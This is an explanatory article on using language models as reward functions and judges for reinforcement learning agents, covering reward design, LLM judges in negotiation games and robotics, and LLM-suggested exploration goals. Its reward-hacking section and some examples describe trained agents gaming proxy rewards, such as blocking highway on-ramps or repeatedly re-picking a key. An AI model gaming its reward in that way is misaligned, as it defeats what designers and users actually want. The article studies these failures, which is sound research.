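# Language models as reward signals for reinforcement learning agents

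## Rewards, and how a language model can supply them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The system tries actions without being shown the right one, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned higher rewards. Game-playing programs, robot controllers and chatbots have all learned this way, and in each case somebody had to decide where the rewards come from. Since 2022, researchers have used language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, for part of that job.

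### What the agent maximises

The system being trained is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. At each time step, the agent takes an *action*, the environment moves from one *state* to another, and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called a *policy*, which is usually a neural network that training adjusts. Often the agent cannot see the whole state and has to work from an *observation*, such as a screen image. A *trajectory* is the record of one run, including its observations, actions and outcome.

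Researchers write all this down as a Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards, and the agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected return:

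J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

The E stands for an average over chance, since both the environment and the policy may be random.

*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a grid containing an agent, a key, a locked door and a goal. The environment gives a reward of +1 only when the agent reaches the goal. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, that reward is worth about 0.82 after 20 steps and about 0.37 after 100, so the agent does better by taking a shorter route. But an untrained agent moves at random. Until it happens to find the key, open the door and reach the goal, every trajectory earns zero reward, and the agent has no basis for preferring one over another.

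A reward like this one is *sparse*. A *dense* reward gives informative numbers on many steps, such as a little for picking up the key and a little more for opening the door. Dense rewards ease credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions contributed to a later success. But if the agent is rewarded every time it picks up the key, it may collect more reward by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again than by finishing the task.

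Rewards also differ in where they come from, regardless of how often they arrive. *Extrinsic* reward comes from the task, like the +1 at the goal. The designer can add *intrinsic* reward to guide exploration or learning, independently of the task's reward, and the agent commonly trains on a weighted sum of the two. Many intrinsic rewards encourage novelty. For NetHack, a long and open-ended dungeon game, Klissarov and colleagues describe a reward based on a language model's judgements and divided by the cube of the number of times the agent has seen the same observation in that episode, so the second sighting brings an eighth of the reward for the first.

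### A wish that is easy to say and hard to code

In chess, the reward is easy to specify, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, start from a harder case, an agent that negotiates a salary on someone's behalf. A working mother who needs a livable wage may want the agent to be stubborn, while a new hire who cares about getting on with the company may want it to be "versatile". A human negotiator would know roughly what that means, but a programmer has to decide whether versatility means changing the offer, how often and by how much, and whether an agent that alternates between two offers counts as versatile.

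To test their agents on a bargaining game, Kwon and colleagues needed a definition of "versatile" that a computer could check. They counted an agent as versatile if it never made the same proposal twice. This is a sensible choice for an experiment, but it captures only part of what the word means, because an agent that made a string of absurd offers, all different, would pass.

The usual alternative to writing a reward is to learn one from labelled examples of good and bad behaviour. That takes many labels, and a user who wants something different needs a new set. Whether the reward is written or learned, the agent trains on a *proxy reward*, which stands in for what the user wants and can differ from it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) identifies two sources of proxies: objectives that people design by hand and rewards that a system infers from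 human feedback. A language model that scores behaviour is another source. It makes it much easier for users to state what they want, but its output is still a proxy, and Kwon and colleagues call it a "proxy reward function".

### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, occurs when an agent earns high reward through behaviour its designer did not want. In a well-known example, an agent steering a boat in a racing game learned to circle and collect power-ups instead of following the track.

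Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Take a true reward and a proxy, and write J_true and J_proxy for the expected returns under each. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of policy increases the proxy reward but decreases the true one. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true value 1) ranks above cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2), so the pair is hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom and omits only the kitchen, no such reversal exists. Whether an omission is harmless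 depends on how the combined value of the omitted things compares with the value of any single thing the proxy includes.

Expected return is the sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. Skalse and colleagues use this linearity to prove that, when all randomised policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning it rates all policies equally. Outside toy cases, practically every proxy is therefore hackable in this sense.

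That result is strong partly because the definition requires only that a bad step exists somewhere, and training may never take it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the same point: knowing that a proxy is hackable does not reveal whether the trained policy is good, bad or catastrophic. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking by its outcome. It occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has lower true reward than some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. In a traffic simulation with average speed as the proxy, self-driving cars learned to block the highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up, but the cars on the ramps stood still, and the true reward fell below what typical human drivers achieve. This definition is easier to apply to a trained agent, but the verdict depends on the choice of base policy. If the base policy drove badly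 enough, blocking the ramps might not count as reward hacking.

Proxy and true reward can diverge abruptly. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which both rose together for a while, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Someone who watched only the proxy would have missed the collapse.

### The forms a language model's reward can take

The *judge* is the language model whose output becomes reward, and the *reward prompt* is the text that specifies which behaviour it should favour. In the simplest method, the judge reads a description of what the agent did and outputs a score, either a yes or no or a number, which the agent receives as its reward. The score can cover a single observation or a whole trajectory.

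A designer can instead ask for a comparison. The judge sees two items, say two observations from the game, and answers which of them shows more progress, or that neither does. Such a *preference label* is not yet a reward, because it attaches to a pair. To get one, the designer trains a smaller network, the *reward model*, to give each item a score r that fits the labels under the Bradley–Terry model:

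P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Training raises the probability of the answers the judge gave and counts a "neither" as half a vote for each side. The technique comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method used to train many chatbots, in which people make the comparisons. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes replacing scalar labels with comparisons as that method's central move. Klissarov and colleagues used a language model instead of people and found this technique the most widely effective of those they compared.

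A language model can also suggest goals before the agent has done anything worth judging. The model receives a description of the situation and proposes goals, and the agent earns reward when it achieves one. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) describes such a scheme for agents that relay signals. The model receives the problem description and the number of devices in each cell of a map, then names positions where the agents should go. A separate positioning reward steers the agents there. Someone still has to decide how to check whether an agent has achieved a goal, which is simple for map positions but harder for a goal like "make a tool".

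A language model can also judge whether an agent broke a safety rule, given the rule in ordinary language and an account of the agent's behaviour. The designer can subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, or count violations separately and train the agent to keep the count under a limit.

Two alternatives don't need a judge to answer questions during training. In the first, the language model writes the reward function as program code once, before training starts. *OCALM* (Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) did this for Freeway, an Atari game about a chicken crossing a road. One resulting program gave a reward of 1 for reaching the top and a small reward for progress, and subtracted 1 for a collision. An expert can read and correct such a program. Researchers continue to refine the approach in papers including *RF-Agent* (2026) and *MLREF* (2026).

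The other alternative uses embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a text or an image. The designer computes one embedding for the current observation and one for a written description of the goal, and rewards the agent according to how closely the two point in the same direction.

### From behaviour to reward, step by step

Most of the judge-based methods share one loop, which Kwon and colleagues describe in a form that fits many later systems. Suppose the key-and-door agent has finished a run, and its user wants it to reach the goal without wandering.

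Ordinary code first turns the run into text, such as "The agent picked up the key on step 9, opened the door on step 15 and reached the goal on step 22." Many systems store such text as *captions*, short descriptions of single observations or events. The system then assembles the judge's input from a description of the task, the user's wish (given as a phrase or a few examples), the text of the run, and a question asking whether the run satisfies the wish. A second piece of code searches the judge's written answer for "Yes" or "No" and converts it to 1 or 0. The learning algorithm treats this number like any other reward and adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The agent then starts a new run.

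In this version, the judge's reward is as sparse as the environment's, with one number at the end. The preference version spreads the reward over the trajectory. The designer draws pairs of observations from anywhere in the agent's trajectories, asks the judge which observation in each pair is closer to the goal, and trains a reward model on the labels. When Klissarov and colleagues did this in their gridworld, the reward model identified taking the key and opening the door as important steps. The reward model also saves queries, since an agent may need millions of steps and asking a large language model about each one is slow and expensive.

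Every step in this loop can fail. The code that writes the text may leave out a fact the judge needs; if it never mentions the door, the judge cannot reward opening it. The user's wish may be open to a reading the user did not intend. For example, "without wasted wandering" does not specify a number of steps. The judge can also misread a good description. It then produces either a *false positive*, which rewards behaviour that fails the objective, or a *false negative*, which withholds reward from behaviour that meets it.

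The conversion from words to a number is easy to neglect, but it can fail. A judge may ramble, hit its length limit or answer "partly". Kwon and colleagues skipped the episode in the rare cases where their code found neither a yes nor a no. Recording a zero instead would penalize the agent for the judge's formatting. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on training a language model for Indian languages, advises developers to check how often a judge completes its answer and how often their code can parse it before they trust the score.

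Reward models also introduce their own weaknesses. If the judge labelled its pairs before training began, the agent may later reach situations that none of the labels covered, where the reward model has to extrapolate. The obvious remedy is to collect new labels on *on-policy data*, the trajectories that the current version of the agent produces, but this requires more queries. A reward model that scores one observation at a time also can't account for what happened earlier, so it gives an agent standing in the open doorway the same reward whether the agent has just arrived or has been stepping in and out for fifty moves.

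The policy update then acts on all of these errors. A judge that wrongly approves one run in a hundred may do little harm if its mistakes are random. But the agent repeats rewarded behaviour, so if it can reproduce what the judge wrongly approved, it will learn that behaviour along with the task.

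## Asking a language model whether behaviour meets a stated objective

The most direct way to use a language model as a judge is to state an objective in words and ask whether the agent's behaviour met it. Kwon and colleagues tried this with GPT-3 in 2023 on three kinds of game. They mostly chose objectives that ordinary code could also check, so they could grade both GPT-3's answers and the agents trained on them.

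### One negotiation, from text to reward

The method is the loop described earlier, in which one piece of code (f) turns the episode into text and another (g) turns the judge's answer into a number:

reward = g( LLM( task + objective + f(episode) + question ) ), which is always 0 or 1.

The researchers wrote f and g by hand for each game. The user supplies only the objective, once, before training starts.

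One of the games, DealOrNoDeal, is a negotiation over books, hats and balls. The agent, Alice, bargains with Bob, whose policy is fixed, and each knows only their own values for the items. In one sample, they divide one book, one hat and three balls. The hat is worth 7 points to Alice and each ball 1, while Bob values the hat at 7 and the book at 3. The user wants Alice to be versatile. Alice first asks for the book and the hat, and Bob asks for the hat. Alice then asks for the book and two balls, and Bob agrees.

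During training, the code f writes out each move of such a negotiation with the number of items requested. The system puts the task description and the user's objective before this text. The objective here consists of three earlier negotiations, each with the question of whether Alice was versatile, a yes or no answer, and a short explanation. The prompt ends with the same question about the new negotiation. The right answer is yes, because Alice's two proposals differ. If GPT-3 gives that answer, Alice's reward is 1.

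Alice finishes with 2 points and Bob with 7. This is a poor result for her by the game's usual scoring, but she gets the full reward because the judge's answer replaces the points. The stubborn version of Alice, given the same items, kept asking for the hat and one ball until the talks failed and both sides got nothing. Across many negotiations, the stubborn agents reached agreement 82% of the time and the versatile ones 98%. Someone who asks for a stubborn negotiator presumably still wants a deal, but the researchers' definition of stubbornness didn't require one.

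### Results in three kinds of game

Kwon and colleagues measured how often the judge's reward matched the true one (labelling accuracy) and how often the trained agent behaved as the objective required (agent accuracy). The table gives averages over the objectives in each kind of game. The baseline in the Ultimatum Game and DealOrNoDeal is a small neural network trained to predict the reward from the same examples given to GPT-3. In the matrix games, it is GPT-3 with no objective in its prompt.

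| Game | Labels: baseline | Labels: judge | Agent: baseline | Agent: judge | Agent: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Matrix games | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DealOrNoDeal | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. The agent played the second role and had to learn when its user would reject. Each user followed a rule that the prompt never stated. Some rejected offers below a percentage of the money (30% or 60%), others rejected offers below a dollar amount ($10 or $100), and others accepted only an even split.

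With ten labelled examples, GPT-3 and the small network did about equally well. With a single example and a short explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate, but the network, which could not read explanations, got worse. Removing the explanation lowered GPT-3's labelling accuracy by about 32 points and the agent's accuracy by about 29. The drop makes sense because one rejected split fits many possible thresholds. The language model's main advantage here was that a user could give it a reason as well as a label.

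The matrix games were four standard two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Each has four possible outcomes, and the agent picked one. This time, the prompt gave no examples and simply named a well-known objective:

- total welfare, the largest sum of the two players' rewards;
- equality, the same reward for both;
- Rawlsian fairness, the best result for whoever gets least;
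- Pareto-optimality, meaning that neither player could gain without the other losing.

GPT-3 had to define each objective and then identify which outcomes satisfied it. It defined every objective correctly except Rawlsian fairness, which it got partly right. It made more mistakes applying the definitions, and its mistakes increased when the researchers shuffled the payoffs of these familiar games.

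The labels' accuracy averaged only 0.61, yet the agents' accuracy reached 0.88, because several outcomes can satisfy an objective and an agent needs to find only one of them. In Chicken, the four outcomes pay the players (2, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (0, 0), and the first three are all Pareto-optimal. A judge that approves only (2, 2) is less accurate because it misses the other two, but an agent that learns from it will still choose a correct outcome. The agents were right every time for total welfare and equality, and 75% of the time for the other two objectives.

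The same leniency also inflates the result. Agents that learned from GPT-3 with no stated objective were right 54% of the time, although GPT-3's labels were close to random. The benefit of stating the objective is therefore the rise from 54% to 88%. Kwon and colleagues also tuned the wording of the prompt on one of the four games and read GPT-3's answers by hand, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the method would run unattended.

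DealOrNoDeal was the hardest test, because a negotiation can last up to 100 steps and the judge has to read all of it. It was also the only one of the three in which GPT-3 labelled new episodes as training went on. In the other two, the researchers saved money by collecting its answers in advance. They trained Alice in four styles, with three examples for each:

- versatile, if she never repeats a proposal;
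- stubborn, if she keeps repeating one;
- competitive, if she ends with more points than Bob;
- push-over, if she ends with fewer.

Agents that learned from GPT-3 showed the right style 80% of the time, compared with 84% for agents that learned from the true reward. Accuracy varied around these averages by 33 and 27 percentage points respectively, so the four-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference. The small network would have needed hundreds more labelled examples to match GPT-3's labels.

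A judge's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will train an agent. On the versatile style, the network answered "no" 96% of the time. Since about 70% of the negotiations really were not versatile, its labelling accuracy was similar to GPT-3's. But its agent did much worse than GPT-3's, because an agent that almost never receives a reward has little to learn from. When the researchers used GPT-2, a far smaller language model, as the judge, its labels were about 15 points less accurate than GPT-3's, while its agents were about 49 points less accurate.

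### Whose definition of a style?

The "true" rewards in these tests were the researchers' own definitions, some with precedents in earlier research on bargaining. These definitions can overlap. In the sample negotiation above, the versatile Alice finished behind Bob, so she also counts as a push-over. In the sample from the push-over agent, Alice made one proposal, then accepted Bob's counter-offer and lost by 3 points to 10. She never repeated a proposal, so she also counts as versatile. High accuracy in DealOrNoDeal means that GPT-3 could work out the researchers' rule from three explained examples, but it doesn't show whether that rule matches what a user means by "versatile".

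Kwon and colleagues ran a pilot study with ten people. Each participant chose or invented a negotiating style without seeing the researchers' definitions. Four chose styles like "polite" and "considerate", four chose styles like "stubborn" and "ambitious", and two chose "versatile". Each participant looked through ten negotiations by an agent with no particular style, picked three, and said whether Alice had shown the chosen style in each and why. The researchers trained one agent with these answers in the prompt and a second with the yes and no labels reversed. Each participant then rated both agents on ten new negotiations, from 1 (least aligned with the style) to 5. The first agent averaged 3.72 and the second 1.56, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand studies.

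This is decent evidence that a few labelled and explained examples can move an agent's behaviour towards what the user wants, even for a style that nobody has defined in code, but it doesn't show how far the behaviour moved. The comparison agent had learned to do the opposite, which makes a large gap easier to get. A harder comparison would have been the agent with no particular style, or one trained on a reward that a programmer wrote after talking to the user. With an average of 3.72, users may also have thought that quite a few negotiations didn't match the style they wanted. And we can't learn much from ten people reading transcripts of a toy game about how people with something at stake would feel about the deals.

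### Judging single moves and whole runs

In DealOrNoDeal, the language model judges behaviour only once, at the end. When a robot needs dozens of small movements, a single verdict does little to show which of them were useful. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning of Robotic Manipulations via Feedback from Large Language Models* (Chu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes Lafite-RL, a system in which the language model judges individual movements instead. A simulated robot arm had to learn to push buttons or to take an umbrella out of a stand. The simulator gave a reward of 100 for completing the task and zero otherwise.

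Every fourth step, code described the positions of the gripper and the objects. A language model, Vicuna-13B, first requested whatever distances it needed, and a function calculated them. With those distances in its second prompt, it worked out which phase of the task the arm was in, such as approaching the object or lifting it, and answered "good move" or "bad move". The agent's reward was the sum of two terms:

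r = r_env + r_LLM

The first is the simulator's reward. The second is +1 for a good move, −1 for a bad one, and 0 if the code finds neither phrase in the language model's answer. An unreadable answer does no harm here because 0 is halfway between the other two values.

Once trained, the agents that had received the model's feedback no longer needed it. They pushed the buttons successfully in 70.3% of trials, compared with 41.6% for agents that had only the simulator's reward. For the umbrella, the figures were 68.7% and 26.1%.

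The judge has a smaller role in Lafite-RL than in the negotiation game. The simulator already detects whether the arm has finished, so the judge only has to help the agent get there sooner. The scale of the rewards also limits the damage from the judge's mistakes. A run of at most 100 steps allows about 25 judgements, which can earn the agent at most about 25 points, compared with 100 for completing the task. But Chu and colleagues compared their method only with having no extra feedback. The judge was working from distances, and a simple bonus for moving closer to the target might have provided much of the same help with far less computation. Asking the judge every fourth step requires some 50,000 judgements over the 200,000 steps of training.

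More recent systems have gone back to judging whole trajectories, with stronger models and finer scores. *Mobile-R1* (2025) trains an agent to operate a phone. GPT-4o grades the full history of screens and actions on five levels, which become a reward between 0 and 1. The grade depends on whether the agent finished the task and whether its steps followed the user's instruction without detours. Kwon and colleagues had named their all-or-nothing reward as a limitation. A graded score lets the agent learn from the difference between a run that nearly succeeded and one that went wrong at the start.

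*SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for agents that use computers, combines a score for the whole attempt with scores for each step. It averages the step scores because the agent could earn more reward from a sum just by taking more steps. The agent tries each goal eight times, and the learning algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average of the eight. Every step in an attempt gets the same credit, so the step scores affect the attempt's overall reward but not which of its steps the agent learns to repeat.

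A language model can also misjudge a long trajectory because it miscounts. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) reports a test in a simple grid world, where a judge sees the positions an agent visited in each of two trajectories and picks the better trajectory for a given goal position. Several open models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) did badly, mainly because they could not count how often the agent had been at the goal. GPT-4.1 got all 100 sampled pairs right, and its sample answer includes a few lines of Python that do the counting. If a few lines of code are enough to compare the trajectories, the code could supply the reward without a judge.

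### When code can calculate the outcome

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three sources of reward for training language models: reward models that learn from preferences, rules that a program can check, and language models acting as judges. Rewards from such rules are called *verifiable rewards* and are common in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with the solution or run a test. In 2026, several groups used verifiable rewards for negotiation. Their agents are language models that bargain in ordinary sentences, but no judge scores the conversation.

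Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer. Each of its messages ends with a formal move, such as an offer to buy at $35, so code can read the price without interpreting the conversation. For a deal at price P, with the buyer's budget B and the seller's cost C, the reward is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

When the buyer's budget exceeds the seller's cost, the reward is the buyer's share of the available savings. In one test, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained model offered $50 straight away and soon agreed to pay $56, for a reward of 0. The trained model opened at $10 and settled at $30, for a reward of about 0.79. Ending without a deal gives 0, and offering more than the budget gives −1. If the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, any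 deal has a negative reward, so the agent learns to walk away.

The buyer first learned to open with very low offers. Sellers kept walking out for a while, then the buyer moderated its offers and deals recovered. On products it had not seen in training, it earned an average reward of 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4, the best of the models without this training, and 0.01 for the buyer's own model before training. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, studied a seller with three possible buyers and too few messages to bargain fully with each. The reward was based on profit and did not mention searching for the richest buyer, but by the end of training about 97% of the seller's deals were with that buyer.

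A computed reward can still be badly designed. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained models to imitate recorded negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the gains but made deals less frequent. Reinforcement learning then made deals more frequent again but lost some of the gains. The researchers blame the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a deal at a loss. They recommend explicitly penalising such deals, as the buyer's reward above does.

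Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained sellers to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms, and used a formula to reward them for the final contract's value to the seller. They chose not to reward individual turns because that would require either a judge or a rule about when to concede, and either would build in a strategy they wanted the agent to discover. This is a fair objection to feedback like Lafite-RL's, where the agent learns the judge's idea of a good move.

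They also warn that a reward written in code is still a proxy. Their sellers trained against two GPT models, and one small seller, trained at a high learning rate, did much better in tests against another GPT model than against Claude. It had partly learned to deal with GPT buyers in particular. About nine in ten of its messages also contained stray fragments of the code meant for the formal offer. The reward formula penalised formal offers that the program could not parse, but it didn't score the sentences the buyer read.

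All four negotiating styles in the 2023 DealOrNoDeal results can be checked with a few lines of code that compare points or look for repeated proposals. The researchers needed such checks to measure accuracy, but this means that their best numbers come from cases where a judge was least necessary. A judge is more useful for a wish like "polite" or "considerate", and the evidence for those cases is the pilot with ten people.

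Profit is no substitute for such a wish. In Tabacof and Joglekar's experiments, at the lower learning rate, the buyers' losses equalled about 90% of what the two largest sellers gained from training. A firm selling to strangers may accept that, but a new hire negotiating a salary has to work with the other side afterwards, which the formula doesn't account for.

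## Rewarding an agent for goals a language model suggests

The judges in the previous section needed someone to state an objective. In a large open world, an agent may have to learn useful skills before anyone gives it a task. A language model can suggest goals in the meantime, and the agent earns intrinsic reward for achieving them.

### Why novelty is a poor guide

The older approach rewards the agent for novelty. This encourages it to explore, but most new things in a large world are useless. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a television showing static, which never repeats itself, and a household robot that tries every possible arrangement of the furniture. In either case, the agent could keep finding novelty forever without learning anything a person would want it to know.

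People explore more selectively. In a video game, they try keys on doors and climb ladders before they know whether doing so earns a reward. Du and colleagues wanted goals that reflect this kind of knowledge. The goals should be varied, sensible, and achievable in the agent's current situation. Chopping a tree makes sense as a goal, unlike drinking one, but it is useful only when a tree is in view.

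ELLM (Exploring with LLMs) gets its goals from a language model. Its main test was Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. Crafter has 22 achievements, and many depend on earlier ones. To mine stone, for example, the player needs a wood pickaxe, which requires wood and a crafting table.

In the original game, a single "do" action chops, drinks or attacks depending on what the player is facing. The researchers replaced it with separate combinations of verbs and nouns, which increased the number of actions from 17 to 260 and allowed the agent to try nonsensical ones, such as drinking a skeleton. This made common sense more useful than it would have been in the original game.

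### One step in Crafter

At each step, code turns the agent's observation into a caption. Suppose the agent sees a tree, a cow and some water, and is facing the tree. The language model, Codex, receives the caption with a list of permitted verbs, two worked examples and the question of what to do. It suggests "chop tree", "attack cow" and "drink water". If the agent has already drunk water in this episode, the system drops that goal.

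The agent then acts, and a second piece of code captions the transition, meaning the change from one observation to the next. In the main experiments, this caption is just the name of the action, such as "chop tree". A smaller language model, SentenceBERT, turns the caption c and each remaining goal g into embeddings, E(c) and E(g). The system compares their directions using cosine similarity:

Δ(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

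The agent's reward is the highest of these similarities if it exceeds a threshold T, and zero otherwise:

r = max Δ(c, gᵢ) if max Δ(c, gᵢ) > T, else 0

The caption "chop tree" has a similarity of 1.00 to the goal "chop tree" and perhaps 0.40 to "attack cow". If T = 0.9, for example, the agent earns the higher value, 1.00, as its reward. If it then chops another tree, "chop tree" is no longer on the list, so the best remaining similarity is 0.40, which is below T, and the reward is zero. When the researchers allowed repeated rewards, the agent just repeated a few easy goals.

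Querying the language model at every step would have added about 27 hours to a run of 5 million steps and cost thousands of dollars. The researchers avoided most of this by storing the model's answers and reusing them. A later comparison on NetHack used a cheaper variant.

### What the agents learned

About 65% of Codex's suggestions were sensible and achievable. Another 14% did not fit the situation, such as making a table without wood, and 16% defied common sense, such as mining grass. The remaining 5% were impossible in Crafter, although many, such as building a house, were reasonable ideas.

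Agents trained on these goals unlocked about 6 achievements per episode without any reward from the game itself. Agents trained with an oracle, which suggested only valid goals and detected success perfectly, unlocked about 9. Methods that rewarded only novelty stayed below 3. Like the oracle, one of these methods rewarded the agent once per episode for each goal it achieved, but it accepted any combination of verb and noun, including "drink tree". The main difference was that common sense didn't limit its goals, so its low score is strong evidence that the choice of goals matters.

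Some of that common sense came from the researchers' prompt. The agent earned rewards for ten sensible actions, six of which appeared in the prompt's two examples. Du and colleagues also tried a prompt with only two example goals and longer instructions. The share of good suggestions fell to 34%, but the agents did about as well in this phase of training. An unachievable suggestion does little harm in ELLM, since the agent earns nothing for it and loses only the chance of a better suggestion.

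The researchers then tested whether this training helped with seven specific tasks, such as making a sword. Continuing to train the same network worked badly for every method, and agents often unlearned their earlier skills. The researchers got better results by training a new agent and letting the old policy choose half of its exploratory actions. ELLM was the only method that had some success on all seven tasks. Its best version also received the sequence of subgoals for each task, which helps considerably.

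The second test was Housekeep, in which a simulated robot tidies a room by moving five misplaced objects. The system prompted a language model with a yes or no question about each pairing of an object with a place. The correct answers came from a survey of where people thought things belonged. Across four sets of objects, the model was 88% to 94% accurate at rejecting wrong places, but 86%, 88%, 50% and 67% accurate at recognising right ones.

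Each object has few right places, so a single false negative can remove the only reward for putting it away. During the initial training, ELLM tidied more successfully than the novelty methods on three of the four sets. Its advantage was large only on the first two, where the language model had recognised the right places most reliably. Some of the model's "errors" were debatable, such as its suggestion to put a vase on the living-room table, which was not a right place according to the survey.

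### Rewards for the wrong goals

In Crafter, 16% of all suggestions defied common sense, but 32% of rewarded goals did. Du and colleagues point out that the agent can never achieve an impossible goal and seldom achieves one that does not fit the situation, so these mostly drop out of the rewarded set.

This explains only part of the increase. Without those two groups, nonsensical goals would make up about 20% of the rest. To reach 32%, they must have earned rewards about twice as often, per suggestion, as sensible ones. A likely reason is that the test for success checked only whether the agent had attempted the action in front of the right object. To "attack plant", the agent just had to face a plant. The test also sometimes rewarded it for trying to mine stone without a pickaxe.

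ELLM can also reward the agent for a goal it never achieved. The main experiments used perfect captions from the game's internal data, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have. The researchers therefore trained a captioner on 847 human and 900 synthetic labels. Its captions were more varied, such as "You built a sword out of wood", so they lowered the threshold to 0.5.

The false negative rate was 11% on average, but 100% for chopping grass. People had described the result of that action, collecting a sapling, and SentenceBERT did not place this close enough to "chop grass". False positives were a bigger problem, especially between achievements that shared a word like "wood" or "stone". An agent that chopped a tree had a high chance of also triggering the reward for chopping grass. Raising the similarity threshold reduces confusion between different actions described in similar words,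 but misses more paraphrases.

The agents did worse with this captioner but still reasonably well, averaged over three runs. The test was easier than it sounds, because the system captioned only transitions in which the game had registered a successful action. The captioner could mistake one successful action for another, but it could not report success when an action had failed.

### Choosing what the agent should practise

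ELLM's prompt describes the current scene but not the agent's skill. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) instead used a language model to choose tasks that were both learnable and interesting. It measured learnability by *learning progress*, the recent change in the agent's success rate on a task. A task with a steady success rate is probably either mastered or still too hard. But an agent can keep making progress on pointless variations, such as laying out the cutlery in slightly different ways.

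The language model predicts which tasks a person would find interesting, given the tasks the agent already does well. The system multiplies the chance of picking a boring task by 0.001. The environment's code decides whether the agent has succeeded at each task. If the model misjudges which tasks are interesting, the agent can waste practice time, but it can't be rewarded for a task it failed.

In a version of Crafter where the agent did not need to survive, the researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting exactly seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent could not complete. They counted a task as learned when the agent's success rate reached 20%. With GPT-3's choices, agents learned 14 of the interesting tasks and averaged 78% success across all 15. Agents learned 9 using learning progress alone, averaging 52%, and 3 when every task was equally likely,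 averaging 10%.

The researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring, and the prompt gave examples of choosing interesting ones. Agents did almost as well as with a perfect list, which shows that GPT-3 could apply this distinction well. It is weaker evidence that GPT-3 could recognise interesting tasks when people had not already made the distinction. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 possible tasks, the same approach doubled the number learned, but only from 4 to 8.

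In a simulated kitchen with unlimited possible tasks, GPT-4 invented tasks and wrote the code that checked whether agents had completed them. Agents learned more tasks this way than when tasks were generated at random. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends this approach to writing whole new environments. Its task generator can consider only a small part of the archive of earlier tasks at a time, so a language model then compares each new task with the most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is interestingly different.

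### Planning further ahead

An ELLM suggestion affects only the reward for the next action, but making an iron pickaxe takes a long chain of steps. Liu, Huan and colleagues (2024), in *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving*, put suggested goals into a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next and lets an agent practise on imagined trajectories. In Crafter, their system, DLLM, requests five goals every ten steps. The world model predicts the embedding of each imagined transition's caption, and the agent earns intrinsic reward the first time a prediction matches a goal:

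r = α Σ wₖ iₖ

Here, wₖ is the cosine similarity to goal k, or zero if that similarity is below a threshold. The factor iₖ shrinks as the goal becomes less novel, and α sets the overall scale. Doubling α from its usual value of 1 ruined performance. The researchers think the agent pursued the intrinsic reward at the expense of the game's own reward. Halving α reduced performance only slightly.

DLLM also did slightly better with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, although GPT-4's goals were less realistic. About 39% of them did not fit the current situation, compared with 21% for GPT-3.5, but the share that were both achievable and new in that episode was more than twice as high. As with ELLM's shorter prompt, the accuracy of the suggestions poorly predicted how well the agent would learn. DLLM did much worse when the goals were generated without any information about the agent's situation, but it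 still did better than several recent methods, so part of the benefit comes from a general list of things worth doing in the game.

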